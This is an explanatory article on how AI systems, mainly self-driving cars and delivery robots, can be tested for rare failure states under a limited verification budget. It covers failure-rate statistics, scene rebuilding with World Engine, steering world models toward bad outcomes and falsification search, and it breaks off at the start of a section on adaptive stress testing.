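# Testing AI systems on rare and poorly observed states in simulation with a limited verification budget

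## What is a verification budget, and which states do ordinary tests miss?

A verification budget is the total number, or total cost, of the runs and checks that a developer or inspector can spend on testing an AI system. The system may be the software that drives a car, the control policy of a delivery robot, or a language model that answers questions and operates other programs. Testers see only a small sample of the situations the system will meet in use, and many of its worst failures come from situations that rarely appear in that sample. Reliability engineers faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear plants. Developers of self-driving cars later faced it too, so much of the vocabulary below comes from driving. Since 2024, researchers have applied the same methods to language models.

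A state is everything about the situation at a given moment that affects what the system does next and what follows from it. For a delivery robot, that includes its position and speed, the water on the road and the cyclist behind the parked van. For a language model, it includes the conversation so far and the tools and files within its reach. The operating distribution, which software engineers call the operational profile, is how often each state occurs in real use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to vehicles and describes letting a car accumulate miles as drawing test cases at random from that distribution. Here, "ordinary tests" means tests that draw cases at their real frequencies, a method called plain random sampling or Monte Carlo sampling.

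### What one check costs

Each check in simulation has a price in three parts. Someone has to generate the case, a computer has to simulate it, and then a person or a program has to judge whether the outcome counts as a failure. Real runs come on top. With n simulated runs and m real ones, the budget is

B = n × (generating + simulating + judging) + m × (one real run, judged)

and the parts can differ by orders of magnitude. A collision detector judges a simulated robot trip at almost no cost. If a person has to read each transcript of a language model for two minutes, 10,000 runs take 333 hours of reading, and the computer time may hardly matter.

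Judging a run can also be hard in principle. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether that was correct depends on who was near the junction and what the specification forbids. Instead of trying to prove correctness, the paper gives every simulated run a continuous safety score and estimates the probability, under ordinary traffic, that the score is at or below a chosen threshold. Somebody still has to choose the score and the threshold, but only once, rather than judging each run.

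Real runs cost money and may hurt people. Uncommon situations also take a long time to observe, because a tester has to pay for a thousand trips, on average, to see a situation that arises on one trip in a thousand. A simulator can start the robot at the edge of the water without that wait, but the tester then has to use some real runs to check that the simulated water resembles real water.

### Rare, under-observed and failure-adjacent states

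The most worrying states are rare, under-observed and failure-adjacent, so these three properties are easy to confuse. A rare state has a low probability under the operating distribution. An under-observed state has too few tests or real records to establish how often it occurs or how the system behaves in it. In a failure-adjacent state, no failure has happened yet, but one is much more likely than usual. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quantifies this last property as criticality, the probability of a safety-critical event within a given time from the current state.

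A state can be rare, under-observed or failure-adjacent without being all three. Suppose a delivery company floods a test track and sends its robot through 5,000 times. Flooded crossings are still rare, because their frequency depends on weather and drainage, but they are no longer under-observed. Now suppose a city replaces the kerbs along its main shopping street over a weekend. On Monday, half of all trips cross a surface for which the company has no records, so the state is common and under-observed. A robot halfway across a busy road is in a failure-adjacent state, but that state is common because it occurs on nearly every trip. Standing still for twenty minutes during a carnival procession is rare, but about as safe as anything the robot does.

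More testing makes a state better observed but doesn't change how rare it is. A software update can make a failure-adjacent state harmless, but it also makes older records less useful because they describe the previous version of the system. After a large update, much of the state space is under-observed again.

### The failure rate as a sum

Testers usually cannot treat every state separately, so they divide situations into groups, or strata. If stratum i makes up a share wᵢ of real use, and the system fails in it at a rate pᵢ, the overall failure rate is

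p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Zhao and colleagues write the same sum for driving scenarios. The sum follows from the law of total probability and assumes only that the strata cover everything without overlapping.

The sum can be lopsided. Suppose a delivery robot makes 98.9% of its trips in ordinary conditions, 1% in heavy rain and 0.1% over flooded crossings.

| Stratum | Share of trips | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 trips overall | Share of all failures | Expected trips in a random 10,000 |
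|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 98.9% | 1 per million | 0.1 | 1.6% | 9,890 |
| Heavy rain | 1% | 1 per 1,000 | 1.0 | 16.4% | 100 |
| Flooded crossings | 0.1% | 5 per 100 | 5.0 | 82% | 10 |
| All trips | 100% | | 6.1 | 100% | 10,000 |

About 82% of failures occur on the 0.1% of trips that involve a flooded crossing. A test that uses its whole budget on 10,000 random trips will include about ten of these. The chance that it shows no failures is (1 − 0.000061)^10,000, or 54%. Each failure adds 10 per 100,000 to the estimated failure rate, so the estimate can be 0, 10, 20 and so on, but never close to the true rate of 6.1. If a software update doubled the failure rate at flooded crossings, the same test would still show no failures a third of the time.

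Coverage, meaning how much of the state space has had some testing, does not help here. The random test almost certainly reaches 100% coverage of the strata, because the chance of it meeting no flood at all is about 1 in 22,000. Zhao and colleagues point out more generally that coverage criteria show which parts of the input space have been tested but do not provide an estimate of the remaining risk. They count this among the open problems of scenario-based testing, the common industry practice of testing vehicles on deliberately chosen situations.

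### What a test without failures proves

Suppose n independent runs, drawn from the operating distribution, produce no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that remains plausible, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 95% describes the procedure, because a system with a failure rate above 3/n would get through n runs without a failure less than 5% of the time.

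For the robot, 10,000 clean trips support an upper bound of 30 failures per 100,000, about five times the true rate. The bound for flooded crossings alone is much weaker, because ten clean floods are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, or about one flood in four. The shortcut 3/n gives 30% here because it is slightly inaccurate for such a small n.

The best-known use of this reasoning is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that they kill no more often than human drivers in the United States. The human rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

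Even 275 million miles is an optimistic estimate of the driving needed. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would expect three deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 5% chance of passing the test by completing it without a death. A fleet ten times safer would pass about three times in four. Kalra and Paddock call the figure a lower bound and also estimate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so the equivalent test for injuries would take only a few million miles without one. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release and that developers would need other methods.

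That calculation is now ten years old, and one company has almost driven the distance. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By its own figures, crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% rarer than for human drivers in the same areas, with about three crashes where the benchmark predicted 58. The comparison that was out of reach in 2016 is therefore now possible for injuries. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes on their own, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. The company also collected these miles while carrying passengers, whereas the 2016 argument was about what a developer can know before doing that.

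Adding up miles over the years also requires the system and its use to stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), published on a mailing list, quotes a message from the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the inference assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo's use has varied a good deal. In a June 2026 post, Waymo (2026) lists a unified service area around San Francisco, airport trips and a first analysis of Atlanta among the changes since its previous analysis. The company takes the steadiness of its results through these changes as a sign of robustness. That seems reasonable for common kinds of crash, where each period has enough events to compare, but the evidence is much weaker for events so rare that no single period contains any. An average over places can also hide worse results in one of them. Clubic reports that a study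 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body of American car insurers, found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers overall but 4% above it in Austin.

### The error of plain random sampling

The rule of three covers the case of no failures. When there are some, the natural estimate of the failure rate is k/n, the number of failures over the number of runs. Its variance is p(1 − p)/n. What matters for a small rate is the error relative to the rate itself, so take the square root and divide by p:

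relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

The product np is the expected number of failures, so more runs improve precision only by producing more failures. With 10,000 robot trips, np is 0.61 and the relative standard error is 128%, so the standard error is larger than the failure probability being estimated. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 100 failures, or 1.6 million random trips.

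*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) requires a guarantee that the chance of a relative error above ε is at most δ, and shows that (1 − p)/p divided by δε² runs are enough. For the robot, with an error of 20% and a 5% chance of exceeding it, this comes to 8.2 million runs. Kalra and Paddock's method needs 1.6 million for the same precision because it relies on a normal approximation, which the guarantee does not. With either method, improving the system so that failures are ten times rarer makes the test ten times longer.

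Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, named this difficulty and argued that it accounts for much of the slow progress of self-driving cars. They distinguished it from the older "curse of dimensionality", in which the space of possible situations grows so fast with the number of variables that any dataset becomes sparse. For example, covering d variables on a grid of spacing ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^d points. In the curse of rarity, the events of interest are so improbable that most of the available data contain almost no information about them, however large the dataset is.

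Liu and Feng's formal argument is about training, where a learning algorithm improves a driving policy by averaging the changes suggested by many situations. If only a share ρ of situations carries signal, and the rest contribute noise that averages to zero, then using all the data gives a variance at least 1/ρ times that of using only the informative part. When ρ is one in a million, the signal almost disappears. This factor assumes that the noise is equally strong in both kinds of situation, which they consider realistic mainly early in training. In testing, the waste is simpler, since the robot's 9,890 ordinary trips provide information about only 1.6% of its failures.

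Each curse also makes the other harder to remedy. Importance sampling is the standard remedy for rarity. It draws rare cases more often than they occur and weights each result to correct for this, but Liu and Feng note that its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. In 2022, this limited most such tests to short scenes with a few other road users. Deep learning can handle many variables, but it struggles because its training data contain so few crashes. Liu and Feng add that the informative data should include near misses as well as crashes, but not the uneventful minutes before a crash.

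Wang (2026) argues in *The Verification Tax* that better language models are harder to audit. The result concerns calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, and is not a bound on measuring failure rates. If a model errs on a share ε of items, then ignoring constants, detecting a miscalibration of size ε takes about 1/ε labelled items, and measuring it to within ε takes about 1/ε². That is 20 and 400 items at an error rate of 5%, and 1,000 and 1,000,000 at 0.1%. If the auditor can choose which confidence levels to test, the larger figure falls to the order of 1/ε. The 1/ε threshold is plausible because an auditor who checks fewer items than that will probably see no errors. The other results depend on the calibration gap changing smoothly with confidence, and the paper is a preprint by a single independent author, so it deserves some caution until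 others have checked the proofs.

### The share that nobody has seen

Simulated runs can supply the failure rates pᵢ in the sum, but the shares wᵢ describe how often each situation occurs in the world and have to come from records of real use. If the robot's operator records ten floods in 10,000 trips, the estimated share of floods has a relative standard error of about 1/√10, or 32%. That error would remain even if we knew exactly how the robot handles water. A situation that never appears in the records has no estimated share and no stratum.

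The Good-Turing estimate gives the total probability of such unseen situations. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Sort n observations into types and count the types that occur exactly once. Then

unseen share ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / n

If n observations are put in random order, the last one is of a new type exactly when its type occurs only once in the set. Every observation is equally likely to be last, so the chance that the last one is of a new type is the number of types that occur once divided by n. For large n, this is also a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new type.

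Suppose an operator in another city, who has no table of strata, sorts 10,000 trip records into detailed situation types and finds 12 types that occur exactly once. Then roughly 0.12% of future trips will involve a type missing from the records, which is more than the share of flooded crossings in the example. If the robot failed in these unseen situations as often as it fails in floods, they would add 6 failures per 100,000 trips, equal to the total failure rate in the table.

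With only a dozen one-off types, the estimate is uncertain by about a third in either direction. It requires observations drawn independently from real use, so it does not apply to a test set an engineer composed by hand. It also depends on how finely the operator sorts trips into types. The estimate is zero with three broad types, because there will be no one-offs, and 100% if every trip counts as its own type. Finally, it gives only the size of the unseen part, not how the system behaves there.

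### Finding a failure, estimating a rate, mapping where failures lie

People test for different reasons, and a budget well spent for one purpose can be nearly useless for another.

Testers looking for failures to fix should test states where failures are likely. For the robot, 59 simulated floods give a 95% chance of at least one failure. Random testing would take about 49,000 trips to reach the same chance. But because the tester chose to simulate only floods, the failure rate in those runs, around 5%, is about 800 times the robot's rate in use.

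Finding many failures does not by itself make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems by E. Adams, in which over 60% of the faults were ones that each appear only once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing dozens of these helps users less than removing one fault that appears every five years, and random testing alone tends to find the frequent ones.

Zhao and colleagues compare random testing with testing by stratum in a small model. A system has one fault, which causes failures at an overall rate q, and the developer repairs it as soon as a test reveals it. After t random tests, the expected remaining failure rate is q(1 − q)^t. If the tester instead runs tᵢ tests in each stratum i, each with a chance dᵢ of revealing the fault, the expected remaining rate is q multiplied by (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ for every stratum. If the fault is at the robot's flooded crossings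 and the tester runs 10,000 tests, random testing has a 39% chance of finding it, and an equal split over the three strata is almost certain to find it. If the fault is instead in ordinary conditions and causes one failure per million trips, random testing has about a 1% chance of finding it. The equal split has only a third of that chance, because two thirds of its tests go to rain and floods. Which approach does better therefore depends on where the fault is, which the tester does not know beforehand.

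To estimate a rate, a tester must weight each result correctly. Sampling trips at random does this automatically, but it is slow. The tester can also use chosen cases if they know the share of each stratum and how often the chosen cases would have come up within it. Deciding how to divide the runs between strata is a separate problem.

A map shows an engineer the conditions under which the robot fails, such as the depth of water and the speed. The company can use it to forbid certain crossings or to tell whether a new city will have more of them. The most useful runs are those close to the boundary between success and failure, so a crossing that the robot barely survives is about as useful as one that it narrowly fails. Arief and colleagues make a map the first stage of their method. They train a classifier on early simulated runs to mark out the region of failures, then estimate the probability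 of landing in it. They build the classifier so that, under certain conditions on the shape of the region, it may mark safe cases as failures but never misses a true failure. The probability of the marked region is then an upper bound on the failure rate.

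## How does a simulator produce rare situations without more real-world runs?

A simulator can start the system under test in any situation that someone can specify, or restart it from a saved moment, so the tester does not have to wait for the situation to occur. The specification may come from an engineer's script, a recording of a real trip or a model trained on video, and its source limits which situations the tester can produce. Testers commonly use five methods to produce rare situations.

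| Method | What the tester supplies | What comes out | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying a written scenario | A script and a range for each parameter | Many exact, repeatable cases | Anything the script has no parameter for |
| Altering a recorded run | A log and a change to it | A variation on one real trip | Other people's reactions to the change |
| Rebuilding a recorded scene | Camera and lidar data, and a model of traffic | A scene in which the system can act freely | Kinds of event that no log contains; views far from the recorded route |
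| Generating a scene | A text prompt, a layout or a video | Sensor data for a new scene | Behaviour that the model has not learned from its training data |
| Steering a world model | Starting images, planned actions and a description of a bad outcome | A video in which those actions end badly | Outcomes missing from the training data |

### Written scenarios and altered recordings

A written scenario is a script with some numbers, called parameters, left open. In one for the delivery robot, a cyclist rides out from behind a parked van, and the parameters are the distance to the van, the cyclist's speed, when the cyclist crosses and the road's grip. Trying ten values for each gives 10,000 cases, and a fifth parameter with ten values would make that 100,000. The tester knows exactly what every case contains and can repeat it after a software update. But the cyclist never stops halfway or turns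 back, because the script has no parameter for that. Scripts also take time to write. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this manual work keeps test sets small and that the objects in them vary too little.

A scripted test also works only if the system reaches the danger. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) is a simulator that stages dangerous encounters in realistic camera images: an obstacle in the car's lane, an oncoming vehicle or a vehicle crossing from the side. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), which describes a driving model trained on raw video, reports that a faulty version of the model scored above 4 for safety on this test because it stayed away from the road and never met the hazards. By comparison, four established driving models average between 1.3 and 1.6 on the same score in Li and colleagues' own set of scenarios. A tester therefore has to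 check that the planned encounter took place before counting a run as a pass.

The second method starts from a log, which records where every road user was from moment to moment. The tester changes one part of the log and replays the rest. For example, the tester might start the cyclist half a second earlier, or replace the human driver's path with the one that the system under test plans. An algorithm can also choose the change. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) uses an existing tool, STRIVE, to compute new dangerous and evasive paths for road users in 158 recorded scenes.

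Replayed road users don't react, though. A van that braked behind the human driver will brake at the same moment in the replay, even if the robot has already stopped in front of it. Replays can therefore show collisions that would not happen and miss others that would. The recorded images also show only the view from the recorded path, so they are wrong as soon as the system steers elsewhere. For this reason, many tests on logs are open-loop, meaning the system proposes a path that does not affect what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, each action changes the next observation. Replaying a recorded conversation to a new language model has the same problem, because the user's later messages respond to the old model's answers.

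### Rebuilding recorded scenes: World Engine

For a closed-loop test with cameras, the simulator has to draw views from positions the real car never occupied. *World Engine* (June 2026) describes a system that does this by rebuilding recorded scenes in three dimensions. The system is mainly meant to train driving models on situations they handle badly. The public version uses nuPlan, a dataset of driving logs.

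World Engine starts with a base driving model trained to imitate human drivers on about 50,000 recorded scenes. It replays these scenes, executes the path that the model plans, and flags every scene in which the path hits something or leaves the road. It flagged 5,340 scenes, or about one in ten. World Engine calls them long-tail events, but it selects them by whether this model fails, so a common junction that the model handles badly would also qualify. Some of the flagged collisions may also be artefacts of the replay, since the logged traffic does not react to the model's driving.

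World Engine then uses about eleven seconds of camera and lidar data around each flagged moment to build a copy of the scene from small coloured ellipsoids, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. An optimiser adjusts the position, shape, colour and opacity of the ellipsoids until the rendered images match the recorded ones. Each moving vehicle has its own set of ellipsoids, so an engineer can move or delete the vehicle without changing the street behind it.

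The next step varies the traffic. A diffusion model, which generates output by gradually removing random noise, produces paths for all surrounding road users at once. World Engine controls these paths by choosing the road users' destinations in one of two ways. "Scenario copy" shifts the destination of every road user within about ten metres by up to one metre, which gives a slightly different version of the same encounter. "Intent attack" sends one of the three or so nearest road users to within a metre or two of the car's own destination, so their paths are likely to conflict. A program discards variants in which a road user leaves the road or a collision is unavoidable from the start. With the paper's example settings, it stops after ten valid variants of a scene or thirty failed attempts in a row.

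Finally, the driving model is trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Hitting a moving road user or leaving the road reduces the reward to zero. Otherwise, the reward combines progress, comfort and the time left before a possible collision. A penalty for departing too far from the base model and a share of real logs in the training data protect the model's ordinary driving. This stage used 31,508 frames generated from the flagged scenes.

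The test set has 12,146 held-out scenes, but the closed-loop results come from only 288 of them, chosen because baseline models tend to fail there. A run lasts four seconds and succeeds if the car neither collides nor leaves the road. The surrounding cars follow a fixed rule for keeping their distance from the vehicle ahead, which is simpler than the learned traffic used in training. The table compares the base model with versions that received different further training.

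| Further training | Success rate (%) | Progress | Overall driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 73.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary logs | 69.6 | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Failure-prone logs | 73.4 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of failure-prone scenes | 87.2 | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Interactive runs, without the learned traffic model | 78.0 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Full World Engine | 88.9 | 47.7 | 70.1 |

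The full method reduces failures from about 76 to 32 of the 288 scenes. With this many scenes, the standard error of a success rate near 89% is about 1.9 percentage points, so the 15-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead over synthetic replays is only about five scenes and could be luck. The versions trained on logs did no better than the base model on the same scenes. This suggests that the results were not inflated much by choosing scenes where older models had failed, which could make any new model look better.

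The progress column matters because a car can survive four seconds by hardly moving. Synthetic replays produce such caution, with the second-best success rate but by far the least progress. Adding the learned traffic model also raises success by 11 points but lowers progress by 9.

*OnCue* (2026), which generates encounters with road users hidden from the car's view, shows a similar drawback. After training on its generated cases, one planner covered 41 metres instead of 53 in eight seconds when the hazard was absent, and a second covered 38 instead of 52. Both also stopped much more often. A developer who tests only the dangerous cases would miss these changes.

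*World Engine* also reports that the version that started from 50,000 scenes does better than a model trained on all 103,000. It claims that matching its closed-loop gains would take at least ten times as much data, but this is an extrapolation beyond the largest dataset tested.

### Better training is not yet evidence about testing

All these results show that training on failure-prone scenes improves a driving model on similar scenes in the same simulator. A tester needs to know whether a model that fails in a rebuilt scene would also fail on the road, and how closely the two failure rates agree. The nuPlan experiments do not include this comparison. The base model's 26% failure rate is not an estimate of its risk in traffic either, because the researchers selected the 288 scenes for their difficulty.

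*World Engine* comes closer to real-world use by testing a version of Huawei's driving system, whose base model had learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, further training reduced collisions by 45.5% in 643 cases where another car cuts in. Across 1,206 other rare cases, it reduced collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8% and collisions at intersections by 24.1%. Collisions with moving objects also fell by 13.2% in 10,986 ordinary cases, so the model did not become worse at everyday driving. The reliability of these percentages depends on the number of collisions behind them, since a fall from 11 to 6 and a fall from 110 to 60 are both 45.5%.

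The road test covered 200 kilometres in Shanghai. The safety driver had to intervene once with the base model, when it failed to respond to a car cutting in, and never with the newer one. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the newer model is safer. If both models needed one intervention per 200 kilometres on average, the newer one would still finish the test without any 37% of the time. By the rule of three, 200 kilometres without an intervention excludes only rates above about one per 67 kilometres.

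The platform could still be useful for testing. Eight GPUs ran 576 scenes in about 25 minutes. At each step, the driving model took about 3.8 seconds and rendering took half a second. Running the system under test therefore took up most of the simulation time, and faster rendering would save little.

World Engine cannot find a type of danger that is missing from its driving logs, and its images deteriorate when the simulated car moves far from the original route. According to the paper, its pedestrians and cyclists are also less realistic than its other traffic. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) inserts new road users into rebuilt scenes to create situations that the source logs do not contain, but somebody still has to specify those situations in advance.

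### Generating scenes from text and video

A world model can create a scene without a recording of that event. GAIA-1, one of the first large world models for driving, produced several seconds of video from text, driving actions and maps, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). In February 2026, Waymo announced a much broader system, the Waymo World Model. It is adapted from Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, so that its driving software gets the same kinds of input as from real sensors.

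Engineers can control the Waymo World Model in three ways:

- Driving action control changes what the car does. An engineer can take a recorded drive in which the car yielded and see what might have happened if it had gone ahead.
- Scene layout control changes the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- Language control changes the weather or the time of day, or creates an entire scene from a written prompt.

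Waymo's system can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded. The company's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it. Its fleet need not have encountered any of these, because the system generates the images using Genie 3's general training. Waymo also says the model keeps its images consistent when the car leaves the recorded route, whereas Gaussian splatting breaks down there.

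This would suit the operator of the delivery robot, who has ten recorded floods and wants thousands. But The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo's announcement gave no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The announcement shows a range of scenes, but not how accurately they respond to the car or whether they have revealed failures that other tests missed. General video may teach a model what a flooded street looks like without teaching it how a particular vehicle brakes in thirty centimetres of water. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that a plausible video does not establish that a model captures the effects of actions. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that generated driving worlds often look convincing but are physically unrealistic.

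Li and colleagues combine generation with reconstruction, so more of the scene is based on real data. A tester writes a prompt such as "a white car is driving directly ahead". One model creates an image of the car, and another turns it into a three-dimensional object. The language model GPT-4o then sets a realistic size for the object and plans the car's path using a view of the scene from above. The simulator places the car in a street rebuilt from a real recording, and a video model repairs visual faults before the system under test receives the images.

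Forty-seven recorded clips yielded 300 scenarios of eight types. The four driving models tested collided in 85% to 88% of them. DiffusionDrive had the fewest collisions, with about one fewer than the next-best model, but VAD scored much better (39 against 27 out of 100) on a measure that accounts for what the car hit and how fast it was going.

The 300 scenarios also carry less information than 300 independent ones, because each clip supplies about six. If a driving model misreads a street, it may fail in all the scenarios set there. With m scenarios per clip and a correlation ρ between results from the same clip, the equivalent number of independent scenarios is

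n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation is 0.5, a value used only for illustration, the 300 scenarios provide as much information as about 81 independent ones. The same reduction applies to World Engine's variants of a single log, and a tester who ignores it will report error margins that are too narrow.

### Steering a world model toward a bad outcome

When a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans, the beans may or may not spill. A world model that has learned this can produce either future, but a tester who generates only a few videos may never see the spill. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for the bad outcome directly.

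Their method relies on a property of the diffusion models that generate such videos. Once the tester fixes the starting images and the planned actions, the only remaining source of variation is the random noise from which generation begins. Each noise vector gives one video, so choosing the noise means choosing the future. StressDream starts with random noise, generates the video and asks a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images and video, whether the described event occurs. The score is

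log P(yes) − log P(no)

The method then changes the noise slightly in the direction that raises the score and repeats this 10 to 20 times.

This search produces absurd videos if left unconstrained, because it can find noise that the model would never receive in normal use. StressDream therefore adds a second score for plausibility. For the driving model, the noise is a vector of 921,600 numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the magnitude of such a vector is almost always close to √921,600 = 960. A vector of zeros has the highest probability density, but random sampling will practically never produce anything near it. The plausibility score keeps the magnitude close to 960 and penalises patterns that random noise would not contain.

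Seo and colleagues first tried this on a toy car that turns the wrong way on 20% of its steps. Because they knew the car's rules, they could calculate which of 5,000 planned trajectories could end in failure. StressDream identified the dangerous plans reliably and raised few false alarms. Without the plausibility score, it flagged many safe plans. With a robot arm, the share of known failures it detected rose from 54% to 94%. All 100 trajectories in that test had ended in failure, so it did not measure how many successful actions the method would wrongly flag. In the picture examples, steering did not make beans spill from a closed bag, which offers some reassurance about false alarms.

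They also used the steered videos when training a robot policy, giving less weight to demonstrations that could easily have gone wrong, and the policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%. As with World Engine, this is a benefit for training.

Steering cannot add an outcome that the world model has not learned. When Seo and colleagues tried to steer Vista, a driving world model, toward a collision, they succeeded only after training it on collision videos. The original version did worse with steering than the retrained version did with random noise. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* attributes this weakness to the training data. Human drivers get out of most dangerous situations unharmed, so a model trained on their recordings learns to predict safe outcomes. Given dashcam footage from just before real crashes, Vista and another model, GEM, often generated futures without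 a crash. The paper's remedy is to train on accident videos alongside routine driving.

Cost is another limit. Current world models take several minutes to generate one video, and every steering step requires a new one.

### Behaviour, frequency and two kinds of coverage

None of these methods measures how often a situation occurs, so the shares wᵢ still have to come from records of real use. If an "intent attack" ends in a collision in six of ten variants, that 60% reflects how World Engine chose the other driver's destination. A world model's own frequencies are no more reliable. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, about 40% of the original training clips show a crash, which is sensible for learning what crashes look like but far higher than the share of real trips that end in one.

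The difference matters when a developer reports coverage, which can mean the share of strata that testers have visited or the share of real use that those strata represent. Suppose the delivery company divides its trips into 50 types. Ten everyday types make up 99.5% of trips, and each of the other 40 makes up 0.0125%, or one trip in 8,000. The company has tested the everyday types. It then simulates 30 of the rare ones, and later uses a world model to add 50 types that have never appeared in its records, such as trips that encounter tornadoes or elephants.

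| Stage of testing | Types tested | Coverage by type | Coverage by recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday types only | 10 of 50 | 20% | 99.5% |
| After simulating 30 rare types | 40 of 50 | 80% | 99.875% |
| After adding 50 exotic types | 90 of 100 | 90% | 99.875% |

The first round of simulation quadruples the number of trip types covered but raises the share of real trips covered by less than half a percentage point. It may still be the most valuable testing the company does. If the robot fails on 5% of trips of these 30 types, they cause about 19 failures per 100,000 trips overall, compared with about 0.1 from the everyday types if it fails on one in a million of those trips.

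Coverage by use at least puts an upper limit on the risk from untested types. After the first round, ten known types remain untested, which together account for 0.125% of trips. Even if the robot failed on every one of those trips, they would add at most 125 failures per 100,000. Before the simulation, the limit was 500. Testing the exotic scenes raises coverage by type to 90% but leaves the limit at 125. The limit covers only types that appear in the company's records. Coverage by type gives no such limit, and the company can raise it by inventing more types and testing them.

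## How do testers search for failures when each simulated run is costly?

Testers can simulate only some of the situations that the delivery robot might meet. Its scripted encounter with the cyclist already had 10,000 cases. If the cyclist can instead choose among five movements every half second for ten seconds, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible rides. Testers therefore use the results of earlier runs to choose the next one.

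Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call anything that varies in the environment a disturbance. It may be a cyclist's movement, a gust of wind or an error in a sensor reading. A run then depends on a sequence x of disturbances, one for each time step, and a model built from data or expert judgement gives the probability p(x) of that sequence. The survey distinguishes two kinds of search:

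- Falsification looks for any x that makes the system fail.
- Most-likely-failure search looks for the x with the highest p(x) among all those that make the system fail.

The difference between falsification and most-likely-failure search matters because testers can nearly always find some failure. If a cyclist swerves into the robot from a metre away, no software could prevent the collision, yet it counts as a successful falsification. A most-likely-failure search might instead find a failure in which the cyclist rides normally but a faulty sensor reading places them half a metre too far to the left.

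### A safety margin gives the search a direction

Suppose the robot must always stay at least 0.5 metres from the cyclist. If d(t) is the distance between them at time t, the safety margin of a run is

margin = (smallest d(t) during the run) − 0.5

The margin is the closest distance between the cyclist and the robot minus the required 0.5 metres, and a negative margin is a failure. Suppose the cyclist comes within 4 metres of the robot in one run and 0.6 metres in another. Both runs pass, so a search that uses only pass/fail results cannot rank them, and it does no better than guessing until it finds a failure. The margins are 3.5 and 0.1 metres, so a search that uses them can try small changes to the second run, such as having the cyclist set off slightly earlier.

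A search that accepts only changes that lower the margin can get stuck. The cyclist may pass just behind the robot, where every small change increases the distance, even though a much earlier start would cause a collision in front of the robot. Simulated annealing, one of the optimisation methods in the survey, therefore sometimes accepts a change that raises the margin. It accepts an increase of Δ with probability e^(−βΔ), so with β = 2 per metre it would accept a half-metre increase 37% of the time. Testers usually raise β during the search, so that it explores widely at first and accepts fewer increases later.

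For more complicated requirements, testers can calculate a margin called robustness from a formal specification. Two aircraft have a near mid-air collision if they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. They are safe if either distance is large enough, so the robustness at each moment is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100). The robustness of the run is the smallest of these values.

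The robustness value can fail to reflect progress toward a failure. If the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally, it stays at 1,500 even when their vertical separation falls from 300 feet to 50. Corso and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to measure each variable separately and use an algorithm to choose which one to reduce at each stage of the search.

Optimisation methods need only the final margin of each run, but they must choose the whole sequence of disturbances, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. Path-planning methods save effort by branching from the middle of earlier runs, provided the simulator can return to exactly the same state. Reinforcement learning trains a rule that picks the next disturbance based on the current state. It works better with long runs and random events, but training may need a great many runs.

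### Adaptive stress testing

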